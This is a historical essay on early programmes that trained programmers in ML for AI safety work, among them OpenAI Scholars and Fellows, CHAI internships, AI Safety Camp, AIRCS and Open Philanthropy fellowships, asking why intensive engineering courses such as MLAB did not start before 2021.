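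On 2 February 2019, about 90 people attended a one-day workshop on this material at OpenAI's office, and nearly 300 more watched the livestream. The morning had three hours of talks, including one by Amodei on the main problems in AI safety and the work on learning from human preferences. In the afternoon, participants worked on their own projects or joined small sessions. Ziegler, who had known only basic ML thirteen months earlier, led one group step by step through writing a deep RL algorithm.

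Participants ranged from people with almost no ML experience to someone who had built a bot for the video game Dota. They praised the individual help, but many either didn't know what to work on or ran out of time. In its review of the day, *Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2019), OpenAI concluded that one day was too short for participants to do projects that would help them improve, and said it would consider longer events. It was also planning a workshop with CHAI.

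More than 500 people had applied for the day at OpenAI, roughly the number reported for MLAB three years later. The similar numbers don't prove that MLAB could have filled its places in 2018. OpenAI was offering people curious about deep RL a day at a famous lab, while MLAB asked for three weeks from strong programmers interested in alignment, so the OpenAI applicants must have included many who would never have considered MLAB.

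### OpenAI's Scholars and Fellows

OpenAI's longer programmes came closer to MLAB in intensity, though not in purpose. In March 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced the Scholars programme to make the field more diverse. It offered people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering $7,500 a month to study deep learning full time for three months. Each scholar also received $25,000 of credit for Amazon's cloud computers and at least an hour a week with a mentor. Scholars had to write a weekly blog post and finish an open-source project. Applicants needed to be comfortable with Python and understand some calculus and linear algebra, but didn't need a background in ML.

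When its first class of scholars began, OpenAI reported that more than 700 people had applied for the eight places. All eight scholars finished, and OpenAI said they were all going on to work or teach in machine learning. OpenAI also hired from this class. It guaranteed every scholar in the next class a job interview, and OpenAI (2019) reported that all eight of them finished too.

The OpenAI Fellows programme was a six-month apprenticeship. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) announced up to six places for people with no formal background in AI research. Fellows spent two months on a curriculum and a research proposal, then four months carrying out the proposal inside an OpenAI team. OpenAI paid them about as much as a selective software internship would, and gave priority to people who could stay on afterwards.

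Six fellows finished in the first class, and OpenAI hired "a number" of them as permanent technical staff. It hired all six fellows in the second class and described each as having gone from a beginner in machine learning to a core contributor in six months (OpenAI, 2019). "Beginner" somewhat understates their experience, since applicants had to show past projects or substantial independent study. Still, at least half of the twelve people who finished, and probably more, got jobs at a leading lab.

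Some trainees soon began teaching others. Two members of the first class, Karl Cobbe and Sam McCandlish, volunteered at the February 2019 workshop, where Cobbe introduced participants to TensorFlow. This slightly supports the argument that experience compounds.

The Fellows programme is the best evidence from these years that a few months of close supervision could turn able outsiders into useful ML researchers. It is much weaker evidence about training people for alignment work, because the topics on offer included robotics, generative models and systems of several learning agents, and some of the people OpenAI trained will have gone on to make AI more powerful. An OpenAI researcher mentored each fellow, and few safety organisations could have supervised many people that closely.

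The nine scholars who finished in May 2021 spent six months on the programme instead of three. According to OpenAI (2021), their topics included AI safety and using human feedback to train models to summarise text. By then, someone could learn to run alignment experiments through a programme that OpenAI had set up for other reasons.

### CHAI internships

CHAI's internships combined ML practice with safety research. CHAI's *Congradulations* [sic] *to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) lists nine interns. Each spent a semester on a research project, mentored by a CHAI doctoral student from start to publication. They gained experience with deep RL and with running a large project, and attended seminars by established researchers.

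The list of nine may be incomplete. It omits Lawrence Chan, whom CHAI (2018) listed in August 2018 among its participants at a weekend workshop for its interns and MIRI's. CHAI reported that one former intern, Beth Barnes, had accepted a position at DeepMind and another, Chris Cundy, had started a doctorate at Stanford.

CHAI's internships probably attracted people who were already close to research. Alex Turner, for example, was partway through a doctorate in computer science. Matthew Rahtz had written an account of reproducing a deep RL paper that Olsson recommended to anyone wondering whether they would enjoy the work. An internship could give people like these a project, a mentor and a good reference, but it was not a course for retraining web developers. It taught interns how to take a safety question all the way to a paper, which three weeks of exercises would not. If the field's later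 shortage was of people who could direct research, the internships were arguably a better model than MLAB.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp also gave people projects, but it had no teachers. Linda Linsefors came up with the idea while looking for people to do safety research with, and a handful of volunteers organised the first camp in a few months. One of its aims was to get round the shortage of experts with time to train newcomers. The teams would consult senior researchers only when they needed to.

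Linsefors and a co-organiser wrote that 32 people applied for the first camp, held in Gran Canaria in April 2018. The organisers accepted 25, of whom 21 could come. They formed five teams, prepared online for about six weeks, then spent ten days together. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, excluding some expenses the organisers paid themselves. That is a small fraction of the cost of an OpenAI scholar, but the camp relied on unpaid work and exhausted most of its organisers.

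Teams could choose topics in ML safety, policy, human values, or the theory of rational agents. One team worked on side effects, the unintended damage an agent does while pursuing its goal, and coded a set of simple test environments where agents move around a grid. Another team started a theoretical paper, which NeurIPS, one of the main ML conferences, accepted in 2021. Paul Christiano funded a third team to continue its work. At least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety. Many of the others had already made up their minds or were junior researchers.

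For the second camp, in Prague that October, the organisers lengthened the preparation to seven weeks. More camps followed, and in 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants, contributed $25,000.

Judging by the projects they published, perhaps seven teams from the first four camps, with about 25 people in total, wrote software for learning agents or ran experiments on them. One team built a benchmark for systems that infer a person's goals from behaviour, and another built software to show what a deep RL agent's network responds to. These people practised ML engineering on safety problems, but the organisers expected each team to already have the necessary knowledge, so some of the 25 were probably using skills they already had.

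### Workshops that taught arguments and found recruits

CFAR and MIRI's AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops were meant for programmers but didn't teach programming. They ran from February 2018 to early 2020, with about nine workshops a year and around fifteen people at each. Each workshop lasted four days and cost participants nothing, including travel from anywhere in the world. CFAR (2019) described the curriculum as roughly half rationality and half alignment. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the alignment part covered forecasting, different people's ideas of where the technical problems lie, and possible research directions.

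AIRCS did fairly well as a way of finding staff. By December 2019, MIRI had hired six people who had attended. About 250 people had attended by then, and CFAR counted twelve in all, or about one in twenty, who had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research, at places including the OpenAI alignment team and Ought. Three of the twelve had since left their posts, two of which were internships. CFAR thought that AIRCS had played a real part in nine of the twelve cases, but wrote that neither it nor its participants were good at predicting what would have happened otherwise.

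Twelve is more people than any hands-on scheme of the time is known to have brought into safety work. This weakens the case for an early engineering course, because it suggests that some good programmers needed a reason to care about alignment and an introduction to people who were hiring, rather than engineering training. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because MIRI drew many participants from groups whose way of thinking it liked, such as functional programmers, and it hired software engineers without ML experience. A lab that wanted someone to run deep RL experiments would still have had to teach most of these participants.

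MIRI's summer programmes focused even less on engineering. More than 170 people applied for 30 places on the AI Summer Fellows Program in 2018, up from 50 applicants for 20 places the year before. This is better evidence of early demand than the applications to OpenAI, because these applicants specifically wanted to work on alignment. But MIRI described the 2018 programme as more mathematical than its predecessor, and the six interns it took on that summer worked mostly on theory. Some of the applicants might therefore have had no interest in an ML course. CFAR and MIRI advertised a similar retreat for August 2019, where participants would spend just over two weeks studying rationality and MIRI's view of AI safety and attempting open research questions.

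### Grants for individual study

Some people could also get a grant and design their own course. The clearest example is a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis, described in Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). Lummis planned to study current AI techniques, deep RL and AI safety before starting a doctorate in ML. The plan included writing important deep RL algorithms from scratch, working through two standard textbooks, and perhaps attending the next AI Safety Camp.

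Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, was less confident about it than about any other grant he recommended that round. He didn't know Lummis well and hadn't had time to look into the reviews he had received. But he thought having time to study could be exceptionally valuable to people entering alignment, especially those who might otherwise go straight into capabilities work. It also helped that this was the smallest grant of the round, in which the fund gave 21 recipients a total of $875,150.

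The fund made at least two other grants that included some training. Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) includes one for Stag Lynn to improve their technical AI safety skills, and its *April 2020* (2020) includes $40,000 for Tushant Jha to work on alignment and long-term strategy while building skills for that career. Neither description mentions ML engineering, and "technical AI safety skills" could as easily mean mathematics.

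EA Grants, another scheme in the effective altruism movement, was open to funding career changes, and Olsson's guide recommended it to engineers who couldn't afford to leave their jobs. It is unclear how many people it paid to study ML. In the final round, it rejected the AI Safety Camp team that had built the visualisation software.

### How many people received this training

The number of people who received hands-on ML training aimed at safety before 2021 depends mainly on how strictly one defines training. The table leaves out the AIRCS workshops and MIRI's summer programmes because they didn't teach ML engineering, and OpenAI's workshop because it lasted only one day.

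| Scheme | People | Doubts about counting them |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI retraining grants | 3 | One had not finished at the last report |
| CHAI interns, 2017–18 | 9 | Some already knew a good deal of ML |
| Long-Term Future Fund study grants | 1 to 3 | Only one plan clearly included writing ML code |
| AI Safety Camp teams working on ML, 2018–20 | about 25 | No teachers, and some already had the skills |
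| CHAI interns, 2019–20 | perhaps 9 | A guess that assumes the same rate as in 2017–18 |
| OpenAI Scholars and Fellows, to mid-2019 | 28 | Training for AI research in general |

The first three rows give a minimum of 13 people. Adding both of the less certain study grants, the camp teams and the later CHAI interns brings the total to about 50. Including OpenAI's scholars and fellows would bring it close to 80, although a few people may be counted twice. The range of 13 to 50 fits the question best, since OpenAI was mostly training people for other work. That range leaves out everyone who taught themselves from Olsson's guide or *Spinning Up*, who may have outnumbered all the others combined.

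In December 2019 CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, CHAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, so a few dozen trainees would have been a large addition if most of them had got jobs at these organisations. MLAB had 28 participants in its first three weeks. Even on the higher estimate, the earlier schemes trained fewer than twice as many people over about four years.

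## Why larger programmes did not start before 2021

By the end of 2018 the field had a funder willing to pay for retraining, a written guide to the work and a handful of trainees, but nobody used these to set up a regular engineering course. No funder or organiser seems to have announced or explained a decision against one. Their explanations of what they were doing instead account for part of the delay, and one has to infer the rest.

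### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that the organisation recommended about $40 million in grants on the risks of advanced AI in 2017. OpenAI received $30 million of this, and another $6.5 million went to technical safety research at MIRI and two university labs. The $150,000 for MIRI's retraining programme in 2018 was less than 0.5 per cent of the 2017 total.

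Open Philanthropy spent much more on doctoral students. In May 2018 it recommended about $1,245,000 over five years for the first class of its AI Fellowship, seven ML researchers chosen from more than 180 applicants. That is about eight times the retraining grant. *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of these grants, gives the sum as $1,135,000, which would be seven and a half times the retraining grant. Open Philanthropy also recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two more students that year.

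The ratio exaggerates the preference somewhat, because the two grants paid for different things. The fellowship cost about $178,000 a person for up to five years, or roughly $3,000 a month. If MIRI's grantees cost $50,000 each, that was between $8,000 and $17,000 a month, depending on how long they took. Retraining therefore cost more per month but less per person. At $50,000 each, the money for the seven fellows would have retrained about 25 programmers, nearly as many as took part in MLAB.

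The two grants may never have competed. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, investigated the fellowship, while his colleague Claire Zabel investigated the retraining grant. Open Philanthropy called the retraining money a "discretionary grant", a label it also gave the two scholarships but not the fellowship. This suggests that it saw retraining as a small, speculative addition to its main grants.

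The fellowship continued for at least three more years. Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its spending on the fellowship in 2019 and received more than twice as many applications for the 2020 class as for the 2019 class. In 2021 it chose only four fellows from 397 applicants.

| Class | Approximate cost over five years | Fellows | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,245,000 | 7 | more than 180 |
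| 2019 | $2,325,000 | 8 | more than 175 |
| 2020 | $2,300,000 | 10 | more than 380 |
| 2021 | $1,000,000 | 4 | 397 |

Catherine Olsson, who wrote the 2018 guide for engineers, was one of the two people who investigated the 2020 class. By then, at least, Open Philanthropy had someone who knew the shorter route into the field well.

### Why it preferred doctoral students

Dewey (2017) gives the fullest statement of Open Philanthropy's reasoning in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk from the year before the first fellowships. He wanted a professional field to exist before transformative AI arrived, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought a good outcome much more likely if experts had already spent years on the problem and criticised each other's work. A funder could also measure the field's growth, but it could not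 measure whether its grants were improving the distant future.

Dewey thought that academic ML already had people with the skills alignment needed. To build a research field there, he wanted professors who could host students, students who wanted to work on the problem, and workshops where they could meet. Each depended on the others, and he thought money could help start them all. Open Philanthropy had already made large grants to Stuart Russell and his colleagues at CHAI and to Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal. Dewey called the planned fellowship an experiment but had high hopes for it. He expected much of the best research to come from students who had started thinking about alignment early in their careers and had time to explore many different approaches.

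Dewey's argument mainly supports training people to come up with ideas. The engineers Anthropic wanted in 2021 had to build large experiments, often based on other people's ideas. Dewey doesn't mention engineers in his talk, so it's hard to know whether he thought the field had enough of them or hadn't considered the question.

His preference looks fairly good given the later shortage of research leads, most of whom have doctorates. But a doctorate in ML doesn't make someone an alignment researcher. Open Philanthropy chose fellows partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, then gave them "a broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable. In the first class, Aditi Raghunathan worked on making ML provably reliable and Felix Berkenkamp on robots that learn safely. Noam Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison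 was a founding member of the project behind the Go program AlphaGo. Open Philanthropy was trying to interest some very able ML researchers in the problem rather than to staff safety teams.

Open Philanthropy also worried about how other scientists would see the field. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 explanation of why the cause was becoming a priority, Karnofsky warned that promoting lines of research without the support of leading AI researchers could lead people to take the risks less seriously. He and his colleagues had asked for 35 conversations with researchers they didn't know well, and had held 25. Most of these researchers hadn't thought much about the risks. Fellowships for students at Stanford, MIT and Oxford fit this concern well. A bootcamp for outsiders would probably have done less to win over senior academics, though Karnofsky never made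 that comparison.

Limited staff time at Open Philanthropy was another reason. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money, and that he saw few "shovel-ready" grants in AI risk, meaning grants that Open Philanthropy could investigate and recommend quickly. Hiring was still a major priority in his plans for 2018, and he thought it could be several years before the organisation tried to increase its annual giving substantially. To fund doctoral students, Open Philanthropy mostly had to choose whom to support, because universities already supervised them, but an engineering course first needed someone to write a curriculum and find teachers. There seems to be no public record of anyone proposing a large course to Open Philanthropy in 2018 and being turned down.

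### Forecasts and the length of a doctorate

Open Philanthropy chose a slow route, but its published views were more complicated than a belief that transformative AI was a long way off. In May 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). He considered that estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would give at least 1 per cent. He thought the only defensible position on timing was very high uncertainty.

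Open Philanthropy later restated its twenty-year forecast for transformative AI as at least a 10 per cent chance by 2036. Dewey was already using that date in 2017, because he didn't want to keep saying "twenty years". He also said that a major test for the AI grants was whether the work would be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived within about twenty years. Ajeya Cotra's report on forecasting transformative AI came out only in 2020, two years after the first fellowships.

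Karnofsky called a twenty-year window "urgent" from a philanthropist's point of view. He thought philanthropy was good at steadily supporting the growth of fields and institutions, a necessarily slow process. A doctorate is quick by that standard, since Wiblin and Harris suggested it might take four to seven years. Someone who started one in autumn 2018 would have finished between 2022 and 2025, at least eleven years before the window ended in 2036.

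If Karnofsky's 10 per cent is spread evenly over the twenty years, about 3 per cent falls before the middle of 2022. His own estimate for that period may have been higher, since 10 per cent was a minimum, or lower, if he thought later years more likely. Either way, he could take the risks seriously and still think it worth funding people who might not finish until after 2022.

The first fellows were also further along than these dates imply, since only Michael Janner was about to start his doctorate. Raghunathan was in her second year, so on the same assumption she would have finished between 2020 and 2023. Doctoral students also do research before they graduate. Dewey argued that, even if powerful AI came soon, one of the best ways to have experts ready was to find doctoral students who already had many of the necessary skills.

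The forecast did not cover when experiments would start to need many more engineers. That could happen long before AI transformed the economy, and it did. GPT-3 came out two years after the first fellowship awards, and within eighteen months of its release Anthropic was complaining of a shortage of engineers. Someone who was sure that transformative AI wouldn't arrive before 2036 would still have had a reason to train engineers in 2018 if they expected models like GPT-3 by 2020. A funder that expected transformative AI much sooner, but thought the field lacked new ideas, might still have preferred doctoral students. Disagreement about timelines therefore explains less of the delay than one might expect.

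### Who could have run a course

Even a reading course, which needs far less equipment and teaching time than an engineering course, did not appear until 2021. This is perhaps the best reason to think that a lack of organisers mattered more than a lack of funds.

The Cambridge discussion group that led to AGISF lost newcomers, and it suited its experienced members little better because they had to keep explaining the same ideas. Elsewhere, the usual advice to newcomers in 2020 was to read everything on the main online forum for alignment research and talk to researchers. This approach took up researchers' time and suited confident people best.

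The organisers wanted little more than an introduction for people joining their own group. They opened it to applicants around the world partly because the pandemic had upset their plans for a larger course in Cambridge, and the demand surprised them. It also surprised others, some of whom began to consider a career in organising such programmes. Since people who cared about AI safety did not expect this demand in 2021, it makes sense that few had tried to meet it in 2018.

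The organisers also met some resistance from people who had taught themselves from the original papers and suspected that anyone serious could do the same. Others feared that a course would draw attention to artificial general intelligence and inspire more people to build it. One organiser later conceded that it made little sense to put large numbers of people through the course while they had few places to continue learning. All three objections would have applied to an engineering course in 2018, the last perhaps more strongly.

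A reading group also can't easily grow into an engineering course. AGISF's organisers thought teaching ML would take weeks or months of full-time work. They could run their own course with volunteer or lightly paid facilitators who had done the reading, whereas MLAB needed experienced engineers.

Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure could provide such people in January 2022. Redwood was new and found hiring difficult, so it had reason to meet good engineers. Lightcone ran a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk, which must have made it easier to host a course and find teachers nearby. Neither Redwood nor that office existed in 2018.

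Shlegeris and Ruggeri, who designed MLAB's curriculum, were already around, but teachers would have been harder to find. Ziegler was the first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, which had six members in late 2018 and a couple more about to join. Borrowing two of them for a three-week course would have taken at least a quarter of the team away from its experiments. OpenAI lent staff to its own deep RL workshop a few months later, but only for a day.

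MIRI was perhaps the most likely host for a larger programme, since it had the retraining grant and its AIRCS workshops already drew programmers. But it didn't require its own engineers to know ML, so it would have paid much of the cost of training people who were more useful to OpenAI or CHAI. OpenAI had the teachers and the money, but it ran courses for its own purposes. This account of the two organisations' incentives is inferred, but it fits what they did. Redwood was different because its own research required the skills it taught at MLAB.

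### What people could foresee in 2018

Anyone who followed OpenAI's safety work closely in 2018 had good reason to expect some demand for ML engineers. Christiano and colleagues had published their experiments on learning from human feedback in 2017, and Dewey had called them a promising direction. In November 2018 Ziegler, whose team was already moving to natural language, told Wiblin and Harris that language models were "starting to get surprisingly good" and that starting early would give the team more time to make its methods work with them. About four people were working on the language project, while most of the team's earlier projects had involved one or two.

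Ziegler's examples of work for a general software engineer included building a website to collect human judgements, making training run faster and managing the growing number of experiments. Olsson said that some questions in AI safety were "just ready to throw engineers on". Open Philanthropy was well placed to hear this because it had a partnership with OpenAI, and Amodei, who led the safety team, was one of three friends whose technical advice Karnofsky had relied on for his 2016 forecast.

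But Ziegler also acknowledged that the methods could do little. He called the tasks the team had solved so far toy tasks, and the language project had produced nothing groundbreaking. One of the team's ideas, called amplification, was to break a hard question into smaller ones that a person could answer in ten minutes, and then train a system to imitate those answers. He said that ML at the time couldn't manage even the imitation. A sceptic in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that it was better to wait until the models improved. The year before, Dewey had said that a good deal of safety research requires AI to have reached a certain level of capability.

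Researchers also disagreed about which work mattered. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that AI safety was "definitely not one field". MIRI was working on decision theory (how an agent should choose), OpenAI on human feedback, and her own team at Google Brain on making image classifiers harder to fool. These projects required very different skills. People also disagreed about what kind of AI to try to build, and she thought they often left this unsaid. Dewey had met some researchers who expected alignment problems to be solved in the course of making AI useful and others who thought the field needed to "get started yesterday", though most were somewhere in between.

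Disagreement of this kind is a better reason to avoid one large course than to avoid courses altogether. An organiser could have chosen deep RL, as Olsson's guide did for many of its readers, and accepted that the course would be of little use to MIRI's theorists. Most teams that hired ML engineers needed people who could get a neural network to train properly, whatever the teams thought of each other's theories.

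The size of the later shortage was much harder to predict. In 2018 the visible need was for a few engineers at a few small teams. To plan for Anthropic's 2021 vacancies, someone would have had to expect language models to improve enormously, new safety teams to form around them, and those teams to struggle to hire from the software industry. Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic, probably came as close as anyone to expecting the first two, but the company still ran short of engineers.

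An organiser could justify a small trial without foreseeing GPT-3, and MIRI's retraining programme was such a trial. Two completed grants had led to one safety job, a good enough start to justify another ten or twenty grants. At the same price per grant, these would have cost between $500,000 and $1 million. It is unclear why this didn't happen. Shlegeris may have run short of good candidates or of time, and MIRI had other uses for both. It seems fairer to criticise the people involved for not following up a promising trial than for not foreseeing GPT-3.

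Few people have since said publicly whether training programmes should have started earlier. Kidd made the plainest criticism, partly of his own field, when he complained that they arrived late, but he didn't say that an engineering course in particular should have started in 2018. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it should have paid for one. The AGISF organiser who wrote about the course's history thought that years of publicity about AI risk had produced many interested people with nothing to join by the time the course began, but also that it is hard to tell when a field is ready for a course.

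## How long training takes and how well the skills last

In 2018 a strong programmer could probably learn enough ML in a few hundred hours to run experiments under someone else's direction, but learning to choose which experiments to run took years. The evidence for the few-hundred-hour figure comes from a handful of people, mostly successful, who learned deep RL shortly before language models replaced it as the main setting for alignment experiments.

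### What a programmer had to learn

The job required less mathematics than many people feared. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that day to day he used only a small part of probability and statistics, such as expected values, variance and unbiased estimators. He also needed a good understanding of linear algebra and enough calculus to take a gradient, which shows how to change a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Software calculates the gradients, so Olsson thought understanding what a gradient is mattered far more than being able to calculate one. Someone who doesn't understand gradients won't think to inspect them when a network stops learning.

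The software was usually TensorFlow. Google Brain had let Olsson, who knew an older library called Theano, learn TensorFlow on the job, but OpenAI's safety team expected candidates for research engineering posts to write TensorFlow code in the interview.

Learners then had to turn a paper's equations into a working program, and details missing from the paper could matter a great deal. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) reproduced a well-known deep RL algorithm and warned that publications can't always describe every important setting and software solution. Ziegler and a housemate had this trouble with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves an agent's behaviour in small steps. Their version scored far worse on Atari games than the one in Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of deep RL programs. The difference came largely from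 how Baselines prepared the game images, for example by turning them grey and combining successive frames. These details mattered more than some of the bugs in the pair's own code.

Debugging was harder than in ordinary programming because a faulty learning program often runs without crashing but learns badly. Ziegler and his housemate lost a week to a TensorFlow function that silently blocked the gradients from one of its inputs. As a result, the part of their program that should have kept the agent trying varied actions did nothing. They realised this only when they turned that part up as far as it would go and saw no change. Olsson relied on similar checks, such as whether a network could memorise its training data. She thought research code should be quick to change and easy to check by reading, whereas most professional programmers learn to test their code exhaustively.

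Running experiments at scale was the hardest part to practise at home. *Revisiting Rainbow*, a study of a deep RL agent that combined several earlier improvements, reported that training on one Atari game took about five days on one graphics processor (GPU). The full test had 57 games, so one run would have taken about 285 days on a single GPU. A learner could practise on a few easy games instead, but wouldn't learn to coordinate many machines, one of the skills Jones said Anthropic was missing.

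### Six weeks, six months and eight months

Ziegler started with unusual advantages. He had studied computer science at MIT and helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data. Stanford admitted him to an ML PhD program even though he had almost no ML experience. He took leave after two weeks, partly because he had a lot to catch up on and no research agenda of his own.

A few months later he and his housemate started on a list of about 50 key deep RL papers that Josh Achiam of OpenAI's safety team had compiled. According to Olsson's guide for 80,000 Hours, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), they read 20 to 30 of the papers, spending about an hour and a half on each and then discussing it for half an hour. That comes to 40 to 60 hours, at most a quarter of six ordinary working weeks, and in some weeks they worked 12 hours a day. They spent most of the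 remaining time implementing a handful of algorithms, which took two to ten days each.

After six weeks, Ziegler could turn the mathematics in a paper into running code, and both OpenAI and MIRI offered him a job. But he told Wiblin and Harris that his knowledge was still "definitely pretty shaky" and that he had got through his interviews despite gaps in the basics. He learned much of the job after he started. He later wished he had spent a little more time on fundamentals, and he expected most people to need somewhat longer than he did.

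Olsson learned even more at work. She left a doctorate in computational neuroscience after three years and wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT. After a trial project in her afternoons and evenings, she joined in 2016 as a software engineer. She helped build game environments for training agents, then a system that ranked successive versions of OpenAI's Dota player, and later moved to Google Brain. By late 2018 she was working on a project she had devised herself, but she didn't think her technical work had made much impact yet. Her employers had therefore paid for about two years of learning, which a small safety organisation might have struggled to afford.

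*Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* describes how its author, after hearing the interview with Ziegler and Olsson, tried to follow Ziegler's path in 2020 while working full time. This took about 360 hours over six months, with three months on prerequisites and then three on implementing algorithms. The author was pleased with the result but still felt "very much a beginner". If the hours were spread evenly, about 180 went on algorithms, slightly less than the 200-hour minimum in Olsson's guide. Six weeks therefore looks about right for someone who already has most of the background, but too short for many other programmers.

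In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz described a harder project, rebuilding the 2017 human-feedback experiments of Christiano and colleagues in his spare time. He planned for three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took eight. Getting the program to work in even a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. He spent a couple of months looking for a fault that turned out to be in normalisation, the rescaling of numbers to a standard range. The network that predicted people's choices had seemed accurate throughout. Near the end, he repeated runs with different random numbers and found that settings he had trusted worked only one time in three.

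Rahtz spent about $850 on cloud computing, including 442 hours of GPU time, and also used his university's machines. That expense might have put off someone learning alone. For twenty people, the same spending would have come to $17,000, about a third of what MIRI may have spent on each of its retraining grants, so computing costs were no great obstacle to a funded bootcamp in 2018.

### Small exercises instead of whole papers

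Rahtz's experience helps explain why Shlegeris built MLAB around small exercises. One of Rahtz's runs could take ten hours, so he often lost a day when he guessed wrong about a bug. An exercise that covers a single component runs quickly, and a learner who makes a mistake knows roughly where to look. MLAB's participants also worked on the same code with a partner and could ask teaching assistants for help.

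Olsson had a similar worry about replication. She told Wiblin and Harris that people who try to reimplement a paper often struggle because they can't see how to build it in steps, and she suggested a structured online course. Nobody seems to have tested the two methods against each other. Shlegeris said his preference probably came partly from views about ML research that were slightly unusual in the field.

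Redwood Research asked teaching assistants for the second MLAB either to know the content already or to have a month free to study it. This suggests that Redwood thought people could learn the curriculum well enough in a month to help others with it, although it preferred assistants with more than a little ML experience. It warned participants in the three-week course that not everyone would finish every part.

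Small exercises give engineers less practice at working out what to do when they are stuck, which was much of what Rahtz learned. He became more productive when he started thinking for longer before each run, writing down every hypothesis and result, and imagining how the run might fail. A finished replication is also something an engineer can show to employers. A good course in 2018 would probably have started with exercises and ended with a replication, which would have taken more than three weeks.

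### What the success stories leave out

People who retrain and then get a good job are much more likely to give interviews about it than people who give up. Ziegler didn't think many people had tried his method, so his success is weak evidence of the usual odds. When Wiblin asked him and Olsson about failures, Ziegler remembered a couple of people who had done trials with OpenAI's safety team. They were smart and good at software engineering, but found ML too much of a pain and left. One went to work for MIRI, which had alignment work for engineers who didn't use ML.

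These two would probably have done well in a bootcamp's admission tests. Any course would lose some people like them, though it's better that they find out after three weeks than after several years of a doctorate.

Olsson most often saw people fail because they had no specific goal. They wanted to "get good at ML", read a great deal and ended up unprepared for any particular job. A course could help these people more than it would have helped Ziegler, because it would choose a goal for them. It could also provide some of what he had, such as living expenses, companionship and advice from someone who knew what employers wanted. But it couldn't provide his background in computer science, and a course that required one would have taken few people from outside the groups already likely to succeed.

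### From Atari games to language models

Ziegler's own later work is the best evidence on whether deep RL skills carried over. He joined OpenAI in May 2018. Sixteen months later he was joint first author of a paper that applied learning from human feedback to GPT-2, the language model that preceded GPT-3. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the model write four continuations of a text and asked a person to pick the best. As in the 2017 experiments, they trained a second network, the reward model, on these choices. Then they used PPO to train the language model on the reward

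*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*π*(*y* | *x*) / *ρ*(*y* | *x*)].

Here *x* is the original text, *y* is the continuation and *r* is the reward model's score. The fraction compares the continuation's probability under the model in training, *π*, with its probability under the original model, *ρ*. The last term penalises *π* for drifting too far from *ρ*, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model could learn to write nonsense that scores well.

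The team took its PPO code from Baselines, the collection whose results Ziegler had struggled to match before his interview. After the model trained on 5,000 human choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86 per cent of the time.

Old debugging habits were useful too. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected human choices, trained the reward model and trained the language model at the same time. A bug in any of these broke the whole system, and they could often find it only by running one part separately. Rahtz had faced a smaller version of the same problem, with several parts that each looked fine alone.

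Some of the knowledge went out of date quickly. When the AI company Hugging Face reproduced OpenAI's 2019 work four years later, it could run the original program on only one hardware setup. The program needed too much memory for some GPUs, and its old version of TensorFlow didn't work on newer ones. But Hugging Face's 2023 write-up on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, also lists details that anyone who had implemented deep RL would recognise. For example, OpenAI's program normalised the rewards both before and after training the reward model. PPO was still in use and still easy to get wrong in 2024, when *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues) documented more than 20 details needed to reproduce OpenAI's later work on summarising text.

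A course in 2018 would have taught several things still useful in 2022, including PPO, reward models, how to diagnose silent failures and the general routine of running experiments. Its graduates would have had little use for their knowledge of Atari images and old versions of TensorFlow. They would also have needed to learn about transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and how to train models too large for one machine.

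In 2018, Ziegler already thought the exact subject mattered little. He told Wiblin and Harris that he could probably have replicated papers on another kind of network instead, because the important thing was to learn the workflow. By then he was no longer working only on reinforcement learning.

Daniel Ziegler's later career fits this view. *Daniel Ziegler*, a short biography from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists three years at OpenAI working on human feedback and GPT-3, and two at Redwood Research working partly on adversarial training. He then led METR's research on agents. A bibliography, *Daniel M. Ziegler*, credits him with at least 11 papers between 2019 and 2025, including work on models whose deceptive behaviour survives safety training.

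Olsson moved further from her early subject. In 2018 she worked on adversarial examples at Google Brain, and already thought the field would have to move beyond small changes to images. LLMpeople's *Catherine Olsson*, a directory profile, describes later work connected with Anthropic on interpretability and on helpful, harmless assistants. Methods for altering images were of little direct use there, but the broader practice of looking for inputs that make a model fail continued in projects such as Redwood's.

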